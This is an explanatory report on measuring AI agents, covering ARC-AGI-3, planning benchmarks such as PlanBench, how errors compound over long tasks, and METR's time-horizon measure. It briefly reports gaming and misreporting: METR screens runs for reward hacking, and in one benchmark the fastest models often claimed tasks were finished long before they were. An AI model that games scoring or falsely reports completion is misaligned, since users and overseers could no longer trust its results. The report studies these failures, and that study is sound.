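The highest scores no longer separate these models, but scores on the standard harness still do, and Fable 5.2 ranks first there. Smaller models remain near the bottom on the games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of static puzzles, but 2.55% on the games. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, scores 61.3% on the puzzles and 2.82% on the games.

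ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence of how well models perceive images, because its designers meant it to test reasoning and found early on that models could perceive the grids well enough. A harness that researchers built around a few of the public games raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but did not help it on another. The foundation stresses that the games, unlike most real situations, have fixed rules and clear goals, and says it does not regard Astra's result as proof of human-level general intelligence. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4, which is meant to test invention, in early 2027.

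### Moving pictures and sound

The games in ARC-AGI-3 wait for the player's next move, but many real screens change on their own. An agent that works from screenshots can miss these changes. In the OSWorld 2.0 tests, the harness paused for three seconds after each action, so the next screenshot didn't show anything that had appeared and vanished during the pause. Six of the tasks test this problem directly. In one, the agent has to make a booking while a pop-up window moves around the screen, so the button may no longer be where the screenshot showed it.

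Video raises the same difficulty. Models usually process a video as a sequence of frames, often about one per second, and miss what happens between them. Sampling more frames would help but use more tokens. At 250 tokens per frame, an hour of video at one frame per second takes 900,000 tokens, nearly the limit of about a million that eWeek gives for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A developer can save tokens by shrinking the frames, but this loses small text and distant objects.

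To process sound, software typically measures the strength of each frequency in very short slices of a recording, and an encoder converts the measurements into tokens. Some products instead give the model only a transcript of the speech, so it can answer questions about the words but has no information about tone of voice or background noise.

There is much less public evidence on how well models understand video and speech than on how well they read screenshots. OpenAI's September comparison covers computer use, coding, science and security, but doesn't test video or speech. Astra's results on ScreenSpot-Pro and ARC-AGI-3 don't measure these abilities either, since ScreenSpot-Pro uses still images and ARC-AGI-3 uses turn-based games.

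The 30 OSWorld 2.0 tasks that involve editing images, video, audio or 3D models offer some indirect evidence. In June, GPT-5.5 earned 47.0% partial credit on them and Opus 4.7 earned 44.0%, both a few points below their overall scores. An agent can fail such a task because it misjudged the recording or because it could not operate the editing program, and the score alone does not separate the two.

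## Planning a task and carrying the plan out

Computer-using agents now fail more often at planning than at clicking. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers disagreed about whether language models could plan at all, partly because "planning" can mean several different abilities.

### What a plan is

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of permitted actions. A state is a list of the facts that are true at one moment, such as "block C is on block A." Each action has conditions, which must be true before it is possible, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. If an action is possible in state s, it produces the new state

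s′ = (s − facts the action makes false) + facts the action makes true

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one in which every fact in the goal is true. Each action must be possible in the state the previous one produced. An optimal plan minimizes a chosen quantity, which in simple puzzles is the number of actions.

The standard example is Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. It can only take a block that has nothing on top, and only put a block on the table or on another such block. Suppose that C is on A, that A and B are on the table, and that the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

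| Step | Action | Condition that makes it possible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is clear and the hand is empty | A and B on the table, C in the hand |
| 2 | Put down C | The hand holds C | All three blocks on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is clear and the hand is empty | A and C on the table, B in the hand |
| 4 | Stack B on C | C is clear | B on C, A on the table |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is clear and the hand is empty | B on C, A in the hand |
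| 6 | Stack A on B | B is clear | A on B on C |

The problem is hard because the two parts of the goal interfere. A solver that puts A on B as soon as it can has to take A off again to move B, and needs ten actions in total. Starting with B on C also takes ten, because C is still on top of A.

A model that gives the right six actions may have recalled them rather than worked them out, because this problem appears in AI textbooks. Carrying out the plan is a separate ability, and so is revising it if, for example, someone moves a block halfway through. Planning in this sense also takes more than general knowledge about a task. A model can list everything a wedding needs and still fail to account for the photographer and the venue being free on different days.

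### PlanBench and GPT-4

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark that tests some of these abilities separately. Its main set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, whose shortest plans take 2 to 16 actions. The model receives the rules in plain English, one solved example and a new problem. A program then checks whether the model's plan works.

GPT-4 did poorly on most of the tests:

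| Test | GPT-4's success rate |
|---|---|
| Produce a valid plan | 34.3% |
| Produce the cheapest plan | 33.0% |
| Predict the state after a series of actions | 31.8% |
| Judge whether a plan works and, if not, find the fault | 58.6% |
| Make a new plan after an unexpected change | 48.1% |
| Reuse part of a plan given in the prompt | 65.3% |
| Solve the example problem again with its goals in a different order | 76.8% |

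GPT-4 did best when the answer was already in the prompt and much worse when it had to make a plan or track what each action changed.

The benchmark also includes versions in which misleading words or random strings replace the names of the blocks and actions. The problems are otherwise identical, and a conventional planning program solves them just as easily. GPT-4 solved 4.3% of the problems in Mystery Blocksworld, the version with misleading words. When the researchers told it how to translate the words back into ordinary Blocksworld, it still solved only about 10%.

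### The case for an external checker

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues concluded from such results that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. They pointed out that a model spends the same time on each token however hard the question is, whereas real planning takes longer on harder problems. They inferred that models retrieve something similar to plans from their training data. The low scores on renamed problems fit this explanation, because retrieval depends on familiar words.

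The same research group had earlier found that GPT-4 did worse at graph coloring, a puzzle in which connected points must have different colors, when it criticized its own answers and tried again. GPT-4 was no better at judging solutions than at finding them, and its results got worse because it sometimes rejected a correct coloring and ended with a wrong one.

The researchers proposed a loop with an external checker instead:

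1. The language model proposes a plan.
2. A separate program checks the plan against the rules of the problem.
3. If the plan fails, the program sends the errors back to the model, which proposes another.

The loop outputs only plans that pass the check, so its plans are correct if the checker's rules are correct. It may still fail to find a plan, because finding one depends on what the model proposes. The model can also help people write down the rules of a new problem.

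### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models weaken the argument about time, because they can write many more tokens on a hard problem before they answer. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within a week of its release. The preview version solved 97.8% of the 600 Blocksworld problems, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model.

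The improvement was smaller on the other tests. o1-preview solved 52.8% of the problems with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings. It solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, each of which needed at least 20 actions. When the researchers made the goal impossible, o1-preview recognized this in 27% of cases and gave a full but useless plan in 54%. Running it on a hundred problems cost about $42, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up study, therefore still recommended using an external checker, with o1 as a better but fallible source of plans.

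Newer models have done well on much harder problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition. Some of the Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks and needed more than 1,000 actions. The language models had no tools, and the conventional planners had 30 minutes per task. An updated version of the paper, which adds models from 2026, gives these results:

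| System | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the planner Scorpion Maidu with normal names is small and uneven. Gemini solved 44 of 45 tasks in one domain, compared with 23 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 of 45 in another, compared with 31 for Scorpion Maidu.

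Its result with random names is harder to explain as retrieval, although memory may have helped a little. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognized four of the eight domains from their structure alone. It never recognized the other four, but it solved only seven fewer tasks in them than with normal names. Renaming did make its reasoning much longer. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in a smaller model, QwQ-32B, which typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a renamed Blocksworld puzzle.

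Evidence about the quality of the plans is less clear. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, found that Gemini 3 Pro could produce the shortest possible plan for Blocksworld problems with more than 100 goal blocks. Conventional planners, limited to 60 seconds, failed or gave longer plans from about 25 blocks. The researchers, who work for the model's developer, Google DeepMind, say its successful plans stayed at the optimal length. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that it solved about 58% of these problems but only 21% optimally. When they put two goal blocks in each starting tower, which makes the order of moves harder to work out, the share solved optimally fell to 10%.

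These results show that current reasoning models can produce long, valid plans for precisely described problems without tools, even when familiar names are removed, so the general claim that language models cannot plan is now wrong. But a model's plan is still not guaranteed to work. Corrêa and colleagues used a checking program to identify the valid plans, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to solve 115 of the 360 tasks. A model with tools can do better, but often because the tools check its work. For example, a programming agent that runs tests after each change uses an external checker, much as Kambhampati and colleagues proposed.

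Everyday tasks rarely come with a complete list of actions and effects. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on planning trips of several days and shopping for several products. The agents must look up the relevant facts themselves and keep the whole plan within limits on time and money. Leading agents still struggled with these tasks in January 2026.

### How small errors add up

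A perfect plan can still fail when a model carries it out. If each step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent and nothing repairs them, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, the same formula as for meeting all n criteria of a task in Harvey's legal benchmark. A model that gets 99% of steps right would therefore complete 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of tasks with 100 steps. Solving the formula for n gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time, which is ln(0.5) / ln(p):

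| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 690 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,900 steps |

Improving a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes it useful for about ten times as many steps of a long task, although the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps.

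*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on larger puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi with about eight or more disks. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Eight disks take at least 255 moves. A player who knew the right method but got 1% of moves wrong would finish only about 8% of the time. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues argue that the models had the right plan, because they followed it for many moves before they failed.

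To test execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn, a model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. This required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were almost always right on the first turn. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns more than half the time.

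The models' accuracy also fell as the task went on, so the errors were not independent. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a mix of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more mistakes the models made later. Larger models had the same problem, probably because a model trained to continue a text also tends to continue a pattern of errors.

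Written reasoning removed this effect in the Qwen3 models. Without it, even large models failed beyond about six additions in a single turn, whereas GPT-5 with reasoning could do 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could do 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These models are from 2025, and the task is much simpler than real work, where each step may differ from the last.

### Noticing and repairing errors

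The formula also assumes that every error is fatal. Suppose instead that an agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors before they do harm. The chance of success becomes:

P(success) = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

A model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. Repairing half of its errors raises that chance to 61%, and repairing nine out of ten raises it to 90%, the same as if it had made a tenth as many errors.

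Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this idea to an extreme. They had a system of small agents solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error. Each agent received only the information it needed for one move. For every move, the system collected answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. It also threw out answers that were badly formatted, because these were more likely to be wrong. If an answer is right with probability p and there is just one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability:

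pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes would give about a 34% chance of making every move without an error, and a lead of four would raise it to about 99%. But voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. The researchers also fixed the steps in advance, which is rarely possible in ordinary work. A short conventional program can solve the same puzzle.

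Real agents repair errors much less reliably. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in which people had marked the first mistake. Agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. In software projects, a wrong step came after 3.0% of correct steps and 40.4% of wrong ones. Some of this difference may come from hard tasks, where many steps go wrong regardless of earlier mistakes, but it is consistent with the experiment with inserted errors.

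Recovery from mistakes depended heavily on feedback. Agents working on software problems overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages revealed the problem. Agents doing more varied work on a command line usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of their tasks. The tasks may also have differed in difficulty, so feedback may not explain the whole gap.

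When six frontier models looked for errors in other agents' runs, the best of them found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the runs. Rahman and colleagues then trained a much smaller model to find such mistakes. When it chose the most promising of several attempts at each task, the success rate on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, rose from 81.8% to 90.2%.

When an AI agent fails at a task, evidence of its mistake is often available before the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

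One example shows how an agent can stay stuck. In a simulated company, the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner," sent the question to a different person and then waited 81 turns for an answer. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have undone the name change.

Mistakes that produce no error message are especially hard to notice. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested computer-using agents by starting them partway through tasks that had already gone wrong. The agents rarely noticed bad high-level decisions without a hint. Further training on successful runs raised one model's ordinary success rate from 9.2% to 13.8% but left its recovery rate at 0.35%. Training on recoveries worked better, enabling a fairly small model to rescue more of Kimi K3's failed runs than Kimi K3 could, although Kimi K3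 was far better at tasks started from scratch.

### How agents keep a long task on course

Auto-GPT and similar agents from 2023, which relied on GPT-4 to judge their progress, often repeated the same step or drifted away from the goal. One possible reason is that GPT-4 was unreliable at checking plans. It judged only 58.6% of simple plans correctly on PlanBench, and an agent that mistakes a finished step for an unfinished one will repeat it. The standard version of GPT-4 could also take in only about 8,000 tokens, so after a few web pages, the original instructions and earlier results might no longer fit.

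Current models can take in far more text than earlier ones and are better at finding things in it. On a test of finding the right passage in texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, OpenAI reports 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Long tasks can still exceed the amount of text a model can take in, and the notes and searchable history in OpenAI's Codex help when they do.

Notes work best when they cover the whole task. In the survival game of *ASIWorld* (2026), most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, but they lost track of details without an error to prompt them. Progress counters seemed to keep them on task during long loops, but they more easily forgot small final steps that had no counter.

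The main agent can also give parts of the task to other agents. Each one works with a short text that contains only what its part requires, and the main agent has less to keep track of. A separate agent can check the result without the first agent's mistakes in its text. But the main agent has to pass on every relevant requirement, and somebody has to notice if an agent never returns its part.

A separate planning stage does not always help. *Embo-Harness* (2026) tested whether robots performed better when an extra model call first divided the task into parts than when the model planned while acting. The extra call took more time and did not improve the results.

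Agents also have to handle new instructions and missing information. OpenAI says its earlier models sometimes treated a message sent during the work as a new goal and lost track of the original request. In Codex, GPT-6 Astra can ask the user a question and continue with any work that does not depend on the answer. If no answer comes, it may proceed on a reasonable assumption, but it waits before making decisions with serious consequences.

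Even with these improvements, long tasks remain difficult. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 tasks in science, software and other fields. GPT-6 Astra did best, earning at least 95% of the available credit on 37 of the 77 tasks (48.1%). All the models used the same simple harness, so the result does not show how much Codex's notes and search would have helped.

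GPT-6 Astra also repeated itself less than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Early in long runs, 28% of its commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 50% for Sol. Some repetition is useful, such as rerunning a test after a change.

There were 24 tasks that no model solved. Half of these required the agent to find and fix faults in an existing analysis, and Li and colleagues conclude that sustained debugging is the main difficulty. The fastest models also often declared a task finished long before it was. The harness checked each claim and made the agent continue if it was wrong, a safeguard that many ordinary users do not have.

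## The time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, compares tasks by how long they take people. Counting steps is a poor way to compare them because a move in a puzzle is not equivalent to a step in a software project. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length, in human time, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time.

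METR's plot of these horizons against the models' release dates is one of the best-known charts in AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) mention in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and that the plot helped start the campaign to slow down AI development.

### How METR runs the test

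According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organization posts its estimates, the test works as follows:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result. The version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks.
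2. METR pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR averages the times of the successful attempts.
3. Staff connect the model to a harness and adjust it on a small set of practice tasks, so that the model does not fail for trivial technical reasons.
4. The agent attempts each task in the main set six times, starting from scratch each time, within a limit on tokens and time.
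5. METR checks the runs for reward hacking. AI models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them and correct the scores where necessary.
6. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from a task's human time. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those levels.

The second step averages the times using a geometric mean, which is the square root of their product if there are two times, the cube root if there are three, and so on. One very slow attempt has less influence on this than on an ordinary average. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

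The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. About four people usually attempt each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid time, for instance because too few people succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian explain that METR used an expert's estimate for those tasks.

Many of the tasks are similar, so METR sorts them into about 80 families and gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The number of attempts per task can also vary, but eight is typical, according to METR's March research note on its statistical methods (METR, 2026).

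### The formula, with GPT-5 as an example

METR's curve is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no result. If t is a task's human time and p is the model's predicted chance of success, then:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number α is higher for more capable models, and β measures how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. METR estimates both from the model's results. At p = 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is:

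h₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

At 80% the odds are four to one, and ln(4) is about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore:

h₈₀ = 2^((α − 1.39)/β)

For GPT-5, METR's estimates in August 2025 were 2 hours and 17 minutes (137 minutes) at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported on the forum LessWrong. These two points determine the whole curve. The ratio of 137 to 25 is 5.48, or 2 to the power of 2.45, so β is 1.39 / 2.45, or about 0.565. It follows that α is 0.565 × log₂(137), or about 4.01. The predictions for other task lengths are:

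| Time a human expert needs | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

GPT-5's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. It has about a one-in-four chance of completing a task that takes a person a full working day, but it fails one in five tasks that take a person 25 minutes. Someone who needs work to be right 99% of the time would have to keep to tasks of about half a minute, based on extrapolating GPT-5's curve. METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result considerably.

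A model with a constant risk of a fatal error per minute would have a much steeper curve than GPT-5. With the same 50% horizon, it would succeed on 80% of 44-minute tasks but only 9% of eight-hour ones. GPT-5's curve is probably flatter partly because tasks of the same length differ widely in difficulty, so some long tasks are easy for a model and some short ones are hard.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to results from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. The two curves ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats a horizon as a summary of results on one benchmark and as dependent on the type of task and the people used for comparison.

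### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a human expert, not how long an AI can work alone. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. They can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. An agent could also run all night and still fail at a task that takes a person an hour.

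METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them in parallel. For METR, a typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

On tasks as long as its 50% horizon, a model tends to succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Other models show the same tendency. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. The fitted curves predict about 60% if attempts are independent.

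For a user, this means that retrying a failed task often doesn't help, and that a model may be much more reliable than its horizon suggests on a type of task it has already done well.

Nor is the horizon a measure of whole jobs. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do a day of an employee's work, for several reasons that METR itself gives:

- The people who set the human times did not know the project beforehand. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and an employee who knows the code might need far less.
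- The tasks come from a few technical fields. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.
- Most jobs involve other people and goals that a program cannot score. METR's original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later work found a large drop when the grading considered the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

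### From minutes to hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, METR, March 2025) introduced the measure and reported that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026 METR replaced the original 170 tasks with the 228 of Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives new estimates for 14 models, including these:

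| Model | Original tasks, in minutes (95% interval) | Time Horizon 1.1, in minutes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose 55%, from 2.3 hours to 3.6 hours, without any change to the model. The new figure is within the uncertainty interval of the old one, but two articles that quote different horizons for GPT-5 may both be citing METR correctly. Most of the change came from new tasks and from chance, and a smaller part came from METR moving its tests to different software.

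Because the older models' estimates fell and the newer ones' rose, the trend became steeper:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row barely changed, partly because METR reused its earlier estimates for the oldest models instead of retesting them. The 95% intervals for the second row are 129 to 211 days with the original tasks and 107 to 161 days with the newer ones. Because these intervals overlap, the change in tasks alone is not enough to establish that progress was faster than METR had thought. METR believes the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

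The starting date affects the doubling time more than the change of tasks does. The doubling time is seven months over the whole period since 2019, but three or four months for recent models. Accounts of the chart often confuse the two figures. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, gives the original plot a doubling time of four months, although the March 2025 paper's main figure was seven.

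### Reaching the limit of the test

Models soon became too capable for the new tasks. On January 14, 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. She gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed roughly 40 hours. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours. In February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

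Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours and says her forecasts for software already feel much too conservative. But she does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Such wide intervals are typical when a test becomes saturated. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. If the model completes most of the longest tasks, METR has few failures to use in locating the drop in its success rate, and the estimate depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve.

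Small choices in the analysis matter more for recent models. On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following random variation in the data too closely. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older models (METR, March 2026).

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its plot, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. It added no newer models to that version of the plot.

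### The November 2026 update

On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results as evidence on how far models can speed up AI research. METR also included more open-ended tasks that call for judgment, and the models did much worse on them.

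Faisal (2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the leading models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months (roughly 110 days), or increasing tenfold per year. This doubling time is between METR's January figures of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, so it does not suggest that growth has slowed or sped up sharply.

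A simple calculation supports the new figure. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. A 40-hour working week is 7.5 times as long, or 2.9 doublings. GPT-6 Astra came out about ten months after Opus 4.5, so each doubling took about three and a half months. The comparison is approximate because METR changed the tasks in between.

A horizon of 40 hours would also be at the upper end of the range Cotra gave in January, more than a month before the end of the year.

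### How well METR knows the human times

Time Horizon 1.1 includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR timed people on only 5 of them and estimated how long the rest take. Timing people on long tasks is expensive, and many people fail or give up, but these tasks now largely determine the measured horizons of the best models. If experts tend to overestimate how long such work takes, the horizons reported for the newest models are too long.

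METR treats the time a person takes on each task as exact, even when it comes from a few attempts or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with these times treated as uncertain, which made the intervals around the models' horizons 14% wider. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

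METR leaves out people's failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes them, which makes the models look less capable. Suppose one person finishes a task in four hours and two others give up after eight. METR's average would be four hours, although the task would clearly take most people longer. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. METR's use of people unfamiliar with the project has the opposite effect, making the models look more capable.

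The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because if every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is also twice as long, and the doubling time stays the same. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, even an error by a factor of 2.3 corresponds to only about four months of progress.

The doubling time would change if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned its strongest professionals to the hardest tasks, which the public data cannot confirm or rule out. They would have finished those tasks sooner than the people given the easy tasks would have, so the hard tasks would look too short and the growth in horizons too slow. If the guesses for long tasks were inflated, growth would look too fast. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed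 to test the first possibility.

### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates test takers' ability and the questions' difficulty. This let them estimate each task's difficulty for AI from the models' actual results and compare it with how long the task takes humans.

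Difficulty for the models rose fairly steadily with the time a task took a person, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

This matters mostly for models from around the time of GPT-4, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The strongest models' curves hardly changed, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the finding that horizons have grown exponentially.

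They tested their curves by predicting results on task families they had left out of the fitting. Their estimates were more accurate than METR's method on all 12 measures they used, but for most individual models the difference was too small to rule out chance.

Part of Nguyen and Fithian's analysis supports METR's chart. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into human time, the points almost coincided with METR's horizons after rescaling. METR may therefore be tracking the models' ability well even where "minutes" is not quite the right unit. But that result applies to tasks of up to about 30 hours, and they see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising at the same rate on longer tasks, such as those METR added in November.

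A model's 80% horizon can also fall when the model improves on long tasks and does no worse on short ones. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on long tasks also affect its shape at the short end, and improvement only on long tasks makes the curve flatter. METR (2026) acknowledged this weakness in a January note on the measure's limitations, adding that a more flexible curve would be better but that it had wanted a method that was easy to understand.

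On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, far above the 173 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. But its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, compared with 32 for the OpenAI model. A reader who looked only at the 80% horizons could have concluded that Claude Opus 4.5, the newer model, was slightly less capable.

### Extending the trend into the future

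Many forecasts extend METR's trend line into the future. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable trends to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four trends fit the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

METR defends its exponential trend by saying that an exponential curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises toward infinity as it nears a fixed date. That comparison predates the fast growth of 2026. METR also says it has found no sign of the slowdown that an S-shaped curve would predict, but an S-shaped curve looks exponential until it starts to bend.

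Even forecasters who agree that the time horizon will grow exponentially can make very different predictions. If the horizon starts at one working week, a year of growth at the rate since 2019 would bring it to about four weeks. At the rate since 2023 it would reach seven weeks, and at the rate since 2024 it would reach 17 weeks.

### Clean tasks and ordinary work

METR uses the kind of clearly defined, automatically scored tasks that models also train on, so its test may overstate how well they do ordinary work. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, so the dispute is about how much difference this makes.

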